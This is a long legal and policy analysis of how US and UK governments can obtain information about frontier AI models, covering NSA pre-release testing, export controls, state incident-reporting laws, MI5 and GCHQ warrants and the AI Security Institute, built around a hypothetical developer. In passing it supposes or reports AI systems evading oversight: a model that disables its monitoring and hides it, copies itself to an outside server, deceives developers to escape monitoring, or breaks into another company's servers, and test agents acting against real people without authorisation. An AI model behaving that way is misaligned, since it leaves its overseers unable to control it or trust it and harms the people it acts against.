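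Choosing a civilian tester would give a company like Larkfield only limited protection. NIST has no mission to spy and is outside the Intelligence Community, but it belongs to the same department that took Anthropic's models off the market. The NSA has also long been involved in the Center's work. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA as a member of a joint testing group, which included more than ten agencies by May 2026.

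The order settled the main question in the NSA's favour and left NIST with only a consulting role. Officials then told the Center to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. But the Center has kept working. It assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale published a test of chemistry risks in October through a partnership with the Center. NIST now gives the Center the lead on *unclassified* evaluations. Draft legislation that the House Science Committee (2026) considered in June would write a similar centre at NIST into law, making it harder for the White House to close.

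### The framework since August

The White House finished the framework around 1 August 2026 and went through it with selected companies on 4 August. The companies that attended agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants may see the details.

Most of what is public comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. The risks might include more than hacking. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and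 detailed logs of who did. Officials from several offices would join the review. The officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions, which suits developers but means the government sees a model late.

Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an industry conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a model through the developer's own service, running a copy on government computers, or getting a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name any developers or say whether one had shared an unreleased model. He was describing what the NSA would like, not a power to demand it.

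The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group objected that officials were choosing which companies could release products, and which customers got them first, without oversight from Congress. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (Protect Democracy, 2026), the group argued that the documents would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor.

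In September the two sides reached an agreement in the lawsuit, but on 30 October the government refused to release anything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list that the government had to provide:

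- The framework itself is seven pages long and carries the date 31 July.
- The record cited for its legal basis is a draft executive order from May.
- The other 28 records are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

The messages begin on 25 June, five weeks before officials finished the framework, so the government was already clearing partners without it. On 26 June, OpenAI announced a limited release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, and the first messages may well concern that model. The government also said it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. Participating developers have therefore told the White House about their customers as well as their models.

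The government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, and also cites exemptions for commercial secrets and legal advice. Secrecy makes sense for the hacking test, because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. It is harder to see why national security would require withholding every line of the rules on confidentiality and use. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed in early November.

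Two later announcements have made the arrangements harder to follow. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. American AI developers that speak to the force are now speaking to the official who coordinates the spy agencies, though his leadership of it gives those agencies no new right to spy on them.

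### Whether a developer can refuse

Larkfield's consent would mean little if the government could ruin the company for withholding it. American courts accept consent to a search only if it was voluntary, which they judge from all the circumstances. But a company that has just agreed to cooperate rarely goes to court to argue that it had no choice, so the agency's own lawyers would usually be the only people to consider whether the consent was voluntary.

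Critics point to June, when OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request after the export controls on Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company released the model broadly in July, after the administration approved it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", because every developer has seen what the government did to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from the right. Even Sacks, who had praised the 30-day limit, objected to the restrictions on new models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

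The government can also use contracts as leverage, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policies in its section 2. Those policies are mostly instructions to agencies, so it isn't obvious how a company would breach them. The clearest case is a developer that keeps the power to switch off a model that soldiers depend on. Declining a test before release is not clearly a breach, but section 2 also calls for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry", and a cautious supplier might agree to testing in case officials treat a refusal as conflicting with that policy. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to relax limits on military use, although a judge temporarily blocked parts of that action.

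The administration answers that the order creates no licence and leaves the choice to developers. The administration also had a security reason to act on Anthropic's models, because they were unusually good at hacking. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The public evidence shows pressure over when and to whom a developer may release a model, but not that officials threatened anyone for keeping a model from the NSA. Still, the same government makes both requests, so a developer that will soon need a quick release has good reason to cooperate. Like ITT in 1945, it may also not want to be the only company that refuses. Larkfield could probably decline without breaking any law, but doing so would be risky with a large Pentagon contract up for renewal.

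### What the testers may do with the model

Information that Larkfield hands over for a test could be useful to the NSA for other purposes. The order requires limits on use but does not specify them, and it does not expressly forbid using test results for intelligence. The restrictions themselves are in the secret framework or in agreements with individual developers.

The rules on United States persons give some protection to information *about Larkfield*. NSA staff who learn how the company trained Heron need a basis in the Attorney General procedures for keeping or sharing that information, and consent to a security test is a weak basis for putting the training method in an intelligence report. The procedures would protect Larkfield much less against the Commerce Department. If the NSA found Heron dangerous and told Commerce, nothing in the order would stop Commerce from using its export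 powers to restrict the model, and the evidence might come from Larkfield's own cooperation.

If the NSA used Heron as a tool against a Chinese military network, the rules protecting Larkfield as a United States person would barely apply, because the target would be foreign. The NSA would be limited only by the terms on which Larkfield supplied the model. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA has been using Anthropic's Mythos experimentally, both to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA had a special arrangement with Anthropic for this, so the report is not evidence that anyone misused a model submitted for testing, but it does show that measuring a model's hacking ability is very close to preparing to use it.

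NSPM-11 adds to this pressure by directing agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". After 30 days with Heron, an agency will know what it could use the model for.

Kosiba answers that people at the NSA will "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI complies with the law. The memorandum also forbids using AI for unlawful surveillance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service. Neither assurance really addresses Larkfield's problem, because hacking a foreign network may be lawful even if the company never agreed to it.

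Larkfield could not enforce the order's protections in court, because the order creates no rights against the government. It would need a signed agreement stating who may use the model, for what, and when they must delete their copy. It could also insist on running the test on its own servers, where it could see every prompt. The NSA might accept that for a routine test, but it would be reluctant to let a private company watch it probe a Chinese network.

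## Reporting laws and export controls: when companies must tell the government

Larkfield may decline to show Osprey to the NSA, but it may not ignore a regulator acting under a valid statute. Under *Morton Salt*, an agency may demand reports only within the authority legislators have granted it. Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to report on their models, so federal officials have had to rely on older statutes. A few states have passed new ones.

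### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the government could make private industry supply the armed forces in an emergency. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used it in Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Larkfield's data centre, with its 120,000 chips, would exceed 10²⁶ operations in about ten days.

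Developers had to describe the training they were doing or planning, how they protected it from spies and saboteurs, who held the finished weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report their location and power. The duty began with training, so it applied to a model like Osprey even if the developer never released it. The White House official would have known that Osprey existed and seen some of its test results, but would not have learned from the reports how much research Osprey does.

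In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

The Act still lets the government question companies and inspect their records, and lawyers disagree about how far that power extends to AI. Ball and Frazier argue in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that it could not support compulsory testing of models. The power comes from Title VII, which they describe as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the rest of the Act. In their view, this power exists to find weak points in supply chains before a war, and no part of the Act clearly covers a demand that a developer hand over its model.

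Their objection is weaker against a questionnaire. They accept that the Commerce Department may use Title VII to assess the capabilities of domestic industry, and a survey of developers' computing power, security and test results looks much like such an assessment. A developer could argue that the survey was really safety regulation, which Congress never authorised. No court settled the point while Biden's order was in force, and a later President could try again.

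A federal reporting duty would also give the FBI grounds to investigate a developer accused of falsifying its reports.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 replaced its text with one that closely follows California's (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes a third law of this kind, in Illinois.

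| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report incidents | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
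| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk | 72 hours after learning enough to believe an incident has occurred, or 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk |
| Internal use of models | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send summaries of their risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose | The same, but the office must agree to any other schedule |
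| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests. Only staff with a specific need to know may see internal-use reports | Exempt from public records requests. Only authorised staff may see internal-use reports |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Both laws define a reportable incident narrowly. If a spy copied Osprey's weights for a foreign ministry, Larkfield would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury. A developer might not have to report that its model broke into another company's servers, as one did at Hugging Face in July 2026. It would have to report the break-in if it caused a catastrophe, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It would also have to report a model that deceived it to escape monitoring,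 except in a test designed to provoke such deception, if the deception showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

The quarterly summaries are more useful for learning about Osprey. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses internally, and must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. But the developer designs the assessment and writes the summary, so Larkfield could truthfully report that it considered the risk low without saying how many of its experiments Osprey runs. A developer that kept its best model to itself might also earn too little to count as large.

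The public will see even less, because developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model, but "deploy" means making it available to outsiders. An earlier version of California's bill required public disclosure of internal risk assessments. Amendments made the assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

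New York will also require large developers to disclose who owns them. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or who held one in the previous five years. If the Gulf fund's share of Larkfield is that big, the fund's name will be in the state's files. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that California's law gives its agency no comparable rule-making power.

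In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a breach would be especially embarrassing because developers only have to follow a safety plan they choose themselves and be honest about it. The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends California's approach because the companies have much of the expertise and their disclosures give officials evidence for later rules. That defence depends on the state having people who can check the companies' reports, and Ziosi accepts that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

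The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI. A presidential order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. In January 2026 the Attorney General issued a memorandum on a task force to bring these challenges, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). DWT thinks California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could be prime targets, but the department does not appear to have sued over either. In April it joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, which was the only state AI law the President's order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

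Congress could end state reporting requirements more easily than a lawsuit could. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws but let the federal government stop unsafe releases. In California, by contrast, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November that include wider incident reporting.

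### The export controls of June 2026

The Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. This law requires companies to get a licence before they send certain goods or technology abroad. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which the department does not have to publish.

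Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's account, says an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could get round safeguards and use a model's full hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* identifies the company, with some hesitation, as Amazon, and cites an official who said the administration had first asked Anthropic to hold back the models. The main events then took less than three weeks:

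- **12 June:** Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.
- **18 June:** A letter to Lutnick from a member of Congress, Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), called the action a significant new use of export law.
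- **26 June:** Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed off.
- **30 June:** The department withdrew the controls on both models after a national security review with Anthropic, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The first letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

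Mayer Brown found that the department had used both powers in new ways. Export officials had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. They had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or code was transferred. A bill to regulate remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that some members thought the department lacked the power to do so. The military intelligence regulation covers particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners everywhere. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

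The public record does not show how much the government learned from the episode. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, in which the department said that it had assessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Officials must have learned how Anthropic intended to protect the models and who would use Mythos 5. The promise may also mean that they hear about future models earlier, but the letter did not explain it. The original warning came from another company, after Anthropic had released Fable 5.

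Transformer argues that the administration had created the worst kind of licensing system, because the administration acted after release, without a formal test or a published threshold, against a company it was already fighting. The administration disputes the motive. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames Anthropic's unwillingness to deal with the problem. Mayer Brown also thinks the reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

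The critics' description is fair, since Anthropic could not sell either model until officials agreed. But unlike ordinary licensing, the system did not tell the company the standard in advance or require it to submit evidence that it met the standard, which is how licensing produces information.

Export law could apply to a model even if it never leaves its developer. Under Mayer Brown's broad reading of the June letter, a developer may need a licence for foreign employees who work on a model. A similar letter about Osprey could bar Larkfield's researchers on work visas from working on it until the company described the model well enough to get a licence. The department would need to know about Osprey to write that letter, but not to publish a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could list the technical features that bring a model under export controls, and Larkfield would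 then have to check Osprey against the list itself.

### Securities filings and whistleblowers

Publicly traded companies must tell investors about important risks, large spending commitments and their financial results. They must also disclose a hack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, unless the Attorney General finds that disclosure would threaten national security or public safety. These filings could show how much an AI developer spends on chips. They are much less likely to include an unreleased model's test results, because securities law covers what investors need to know, and a model can be dangerous without hurting the share price. As a private company, Larkfield would file very little.

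Employees can reveal far more than a company's filings. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. It forbids AI developers to silence or punish them if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the California Attorney General or "a federal authority". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed the protection, and the legislative analysis confirms that one of them removed contractors. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

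Larkfield's unhappy engineer would therefore need to check her job description before taking Osprey's test results to a government office. A 2016 federal law would also protect her from liability for revealing a trade secret if she told an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This protection would help her only if she suspected Larkfield of breaking the law, and building a model that does most of a company's research is legal.

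The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and cover warnings about dangers to national security and about weak security that could let someone steal AI technology. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

### Passing reports to intelligence agencies

Suppose Osprey disables the software that monitors it and hides what it did, which alarms Larkfield's safety team enough that the company reports a critical safety incident to California. The state's Office of Emergency Services may send the report to the federal government after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 lets it send whistleblowers' reports on the same terms. The clause granting this power does not mention the quarterly summaries about internal use, so the state probably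 isn't allowed to volunteer those, although the act does not expressly forbid it.

New York's law is looser. Its office may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", which the act does not define and which could easily include the FBI or the NSA. The office may consider trade secrets but does not have to. If Larkfield's staff use Osprey in New York, the office could lawfully send a summary of Osprey's risks to the federal government from January 2027.

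Federal confidentiality rules mostly keep companies' information from the public and competitors. The Export Control Reform Act keeps licence applications out of public view unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. The Commerce Department normally consults the Defense, State and Energy departments on applications, so a description of Osprey could reach the Pentagon through routine review. Information that a company supplies in confidence under the Defense Production Act stays confidential unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

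Executive Order 12333 restricts what the NSA may do with the reports it receives from the Commerce Department, but not what the Department may send. To keep the report on Osprey, the NSA would need a ground in its Attorney General procedures. If the report describes a way to break into government networks, the NSA's defensive mission may well provide that ground. If it shows that someone in Shanghai was directing the model, it counts as counterintelligence. The NSA would find it difficult to justify keeping a bare statement that Osprey now runs most of Larkfield's experiments.

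The order's ban on indirect requests also bars the NSA from having the Commerce Department demand Osprey's test results for it. The NSA could properly tell the department which hacking abilities worry it and let the department decide what to require for its own purposes. Minutes of the conversation might not clearly show whether the NSA had asked for the results or only explained its concerns.

The White House official could more easily ask the Commerce Secretary for whatever information the department lawfully holds on Larkfield. But since January 2025, no general federal rule has required Larkfield to tell the department that Osprey exists.

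## The United Kingdom: MI5, GCHQ and British AI companies

Larkfield also has to obey British law, because a few dozen of its researchers work in London and some of them use Osprey. Suppose a British minister hears about the model and asks MI5 how capable it is. MI5's lawyers would start with the reason for the request, because British law has no equivalent of the "United States person" status that the NSA's lawyers would consider first. A good enough reason could justify surveillance of any company in the country.

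### What the agencies are for

The *Security Service Act 1989* gives MI5 three functions:

- protecting national security, in particular against spying, terrorism, sabotage, agents of foreign powers and attempts to overthrow parliamentary democracy
- safeguarding the country's economic well-being against threats from "the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands", meaning outside the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man
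- helping the police and other law enforcement agencies to prevent and detect serious crime.

MI5's head must ensure that the service obtains only the information it needs for these functions and does nothing to further a political party's interests. Keeping ministers informed about important companies is not one of the functions. But the words "in particular" mean that the list of threats to national security is not exhaustive, so MI5 could treat dangerous AI as a threat without Parliament adding it to the list.

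The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives GCHQ two functions. It may intercept signals and interfere with equipment, but only for three purposes: national security, support for work against serious crime, and economic well-being in relation to the actions or intentions of people outside the British Islands. It may also advise companies and the public on protecting information, and the Act does not limit that advice to those purposes.

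These laws protect Larkfield's research less directly than the proviso in Executive Order 12333, because they do not put any company's domestic activities off limits. But they are harder to remove, because a Prime Minister would need Parliament to change either Act, while a President can rewrite the order alone.

### How MI5 gets a warrant

MI5 normally needs a targeted warrant under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* to intercept communications inside Britain. The Act allows these warrants on three grounds: national security, serious crime, and economic well-being where it is also relevant to national security. The economic ground applies only if the information sought concerns the acts or intentions of people outside the British Islands.

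Under section 19 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister, usually the Home Secretary for MI5, must believe that the warrant is necessary on one of those grounds and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, then reviews both conclusions. The Act requires the commissioner to apply the principles of judicial review, which usually means asking whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether the commissioner would have made the same one. The review must also be careful enough to satisfy the Act's privacy duties. If the commissioner refuses to approve the warrant, the minister gets written reasons and can ask the head of the commissioners to decide.

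Nobody has to show probable cause that Larkfield is a foreign power or an agent of one. A British warrant can also name an organisation or a single set of premises, so one warrant could cover the whole London office. Because the grounds are so broad, most of Larkfield's protection comes from the necessity and proportionality tests, and from how closely the commissioner examines whether they are met.

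Parliament amended the Act in 2024 but left the three grounds unchanged. One amendment made it easier for the agencies to keep large sets of personal data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. MI5 could probably hold a database of public career profiles without a minister's warrant, once a commissioner had approved that category of data. Another amendment lets ministers require a telecommunications operator to warn them before it changes a service in a way that would hinder lawful access. The Act defines operators broadly enough that the company behind a chatbot might be one. The government could then learn that Larkfield planned to encrypt Heron's stored conversations, but it would learn nothing about Osprey.

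### Could MI5 intercept the London office?

Suppose MI5 has no evidence that Larkfield has done anything wrong or that anyone is spying on it. The minister just wants to know what Osprey can do.

The serious crime ground does not apply, because building a capable model is legal. The economic ground looks more promising, since Larkfield's managers are in San Francisco and the London office's email would reveal some of their intentions. But MI5's statute requires a *threat* to Britain's economic well-being, and the 2016 Act also requires a connection to national security. A secret plan in San Francisco to cut off British hospitals that depend on Heron could conceivably meet both requirements, but Osprey's test scores would not. The economic ground would be very hard to use if Larkfield were a wholly British company with no managers abroad.

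MI5 would therefore have to argue national security. The Act does not define the term, and British courts generally give ministers a lot of room to decide what it requires. MI5 could also point to an October speech by its head, Ken McCallum. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) included AI development among the dangers in that speech. MI5 could argue that a model able to run its own research might escape control or help someone build a weapon, and that the service cannot protect the country from something it does not understand.

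This argument's weakness is that it applies equally to every AI developer and to many virology laboratories. Without specific evidence about Larkfield, MI5 would be intercepting its email to find out whether there was a threat. The privacy duties in section 2 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* also require the minister to consider whether less intrusive means would be enough. The minister could write to Larkfield or ask a government laboratory to test Osprey with the company's agreement. A commissioner would want to know why neither step was enough and MI5 needed to read several dozen people's email instead.

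If Larkfield refused to answer, MI5's case would get a little stronger because asking the company, the obvious alternative, would have failed, but the refusal wouldn't be evidence of danger. If a London engineer reported that Osprey had copied itself to an outside server and that her managers were hiding it, MI5 would have specific evidence of a threat, and a minister could probably approve a warrant even though no foreign power was involved. FISA would not allow a tap on the same facts, so the British rules are considerably more useful when the danger comes from the model itself.

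Larkfield could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Judiciary UK's *Liberty Annex to Judgment* (2019), the High Court's overview of the Act, lists the tribunal and the commissioners as the two oversight bodies. The tribunal investigates complaints in secret, and complainants don't have to prove that anyone watched them. In June 2015 it found that GCHQ had kept emails from the campaign group Amnesty International for longer than GCHQ's own rules allowed. But a company that loses may not learn whether the agencies watched it lawfully or never watched it at all.

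### Bulk interception

GCHQ can also collect communications under bulk powers, which the Court of Appeal, in Judiciary UK's *R Liberty v Secretaries of State Judgment* (2023), described as not directed at particular individuals. Under *Part 6 Bulk warrants* of the 2016 Act, the main purpose of a bulk interception warrant must be to collect communications that people outside the British Islands send or receive, or data about those communications. The warrant must be necessary for national security, and a minister and a commissioner must both approve it. It lasts six months unless renewed.

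This overseas focus only partly protects Larkfield's London staff. An email from London to San Francisco can be collected because one end is abroad. Reading it is more restricted, because an analyst needs a separate targeted warrant before using search terms connected to a person known to be in the British Islands to find what that person wrote or received. Deliberately breaking this rule is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

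But the rule protects individuals, and "Osprey" is the name of a model, so a search for it would not obviously breach the ban. A search for the email address of a Larkfield manager in San Francisco would not obviously breach it either, even though it would also bring up the London researchers' emails to her. The ban covers only content, so looser rules apply when analysts study who contacted whom.

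Each search must still be necessary and proportionate for an operational purpose that is named in the warrant and comes from a list the agencies keep. A minister must give the list to Parliament's intelligence committee every three months, and the Prime Minister must review it every year. The list is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes anything about advanced AI. If it does, and GCHQ is looking for foreign attempts to steal models, a search for "Osprey" could be lawful. A search meant only to satisfy the minister's curiosity would face much the same objection as the targeted warrant.

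### What the services do openly

Most British AI developers are far more likely to meet the security services as advisers than as investigators. The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises on spies, disloyal staff and physical security, and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre advises on network security. Together they publish *Secure Innovation*, guidance for technology start-ups. It tells founders to put someone senior in charge of security, work out which of their assets matter most, and check who is behind an investor before sharing technical details. Britain's four closest intelligence partners, including the United States, adopted a common version in 2024.

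The government has since made AI a bigger part of this work. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre in October 2026. A day earlier, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the National Cyber Security Centre was helping to plan responses to serious incidents involving AI agents. The new centre may give MI5 more reasons to ask about models, but MI5's statute still limits what the agency may obtain.

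Advisers learn about the systems they help to protect, as an NSA engineer would at Larkfield. Under section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, an intelligence service may use information it obtained for one of its functions to carry out another. What Larkfield tells the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, during a break-in could therefore reach GCHQ's intelligence analysts if they need it for their own work. The centre has promised not to give victims' confidential information to the data protection regulator without asking them, but that promise does not cover sharing within GCHQ.

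If the unhappy engineer works in London, the same section lets her give Osprey's test results to MI5 for the purposes of its functions without breaching her duty of confidence to Larkfield. American law would protect her only if she suspected a violation of the law. MI5 would still need a proper reason to take the results, so she would do better to describe a danger than to describe how impressive the model is.

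MI5 is less free to share information with companies than they are to share it with MI5. If Larkfield asks MI5 whether an engineer has ties to a foreign intelligence service, the 1989 Act forbids MI5 to disclose information for use in deciding whether to employ her, except under rules that a minister has approved. This protects staff against secret blacklists, but it could also leave a company employing someone MI5 has doubts about.

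### The AI Security Institute

The minister would most likely take the question to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a civilian government body founded in November 2023 to test advanced models. It needs no warrant because, like its American counterpart, it works by agreement with developers.

By December 2025 AISI had evaluated more than 30 models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and had shared most of its results only with government and the companies. Its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. AISI has tested at least one snapshot of a Claude model before release. It has also attacked the internal monitors that AI developers use, to see whether a model could get past them. Testing these monitors is closer to what the minister wants, because they can cover models that a developer uses only in-house.

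A company may never make an agreement, and an existing one can end. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but points out that it has no legal power to make companies share models. Larkfield could let AISI test Heron and never mention Osprey. It might also worry about the tests themselves, because in 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed the security of its test systems.

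A committee of MPs wants more than goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including:

- no statutory power to get access to models
- weak controls on models that developers use internally before release
- no duty to report incidents
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

It also notes that cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee is right that a voluntary system depends most on the developers with the least reason to take part. But it accepts that most of the leading models are built by companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. AISI gets to see those models partly because developers value its work, and they could share less with it if it became an inspector. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor,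 2026) similarly describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

Ministers have moved towards compulsory testing of AI models. In July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation might eventually play a part, though AISI was already getting recent leading models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. By October the government had proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. In mid-November AISI still had no power to make companies hand over their models.

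Such a power would be hard to enforce against a developer with no British staff or customers, but Larkfield has both. If the clause became law, the minister could order an inspection openly, and Larkfield could challenge it in court. MI5 would then find it harder to argue that it needed to read the company's email.

### Notices about investors

Britain already has one compulsory source of information about AI companies, but it applies only when ownership changes. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government before they take more than 25% of a company doing specified work in sensitive fields, including AI. A deal completed without the required approval has no legal effect. In the year to March 2025, the government received 1,143 notifications and examined 56 deals in depth.

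When the rules took effect, they covered AI used for identifying or tracking things, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. Larkfield might be covered because Heron can hack, but a model built only to write novels would probably not count. If the Gulf fund wanted to raise its stake to 30%, the fund, not Larkfield, would have to notify the government. Ministers can also examine a smaller purchase if it gives the buyer material influence over a company's policy.

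During a review, ministers can issue a notice requiring Larkfield to provide information. They could reasonably ask about Osprey, because they cannot judge the risk of the fund's influence without knowing what the fund would influence. They could then pass relevant answers to MI5. Such a notice is the clearest existing way for the British government to compel a developer to describe an internal-only model, but it works only if somebody is buying a share of the company. A developer that raises money from many small investors, or already has enough, might never receive one.

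### Asking an ally

Britain and the United States have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s, and each treats the other's companies as foreign. GCHQ could intercept communications at Larkfield's San Francisco headquarters for a national security purpose, and it has no rule like the American one on United States persons. The White House official might therefore wonder whether GCHQ could find out what the NSA is not allowed to find out itself.

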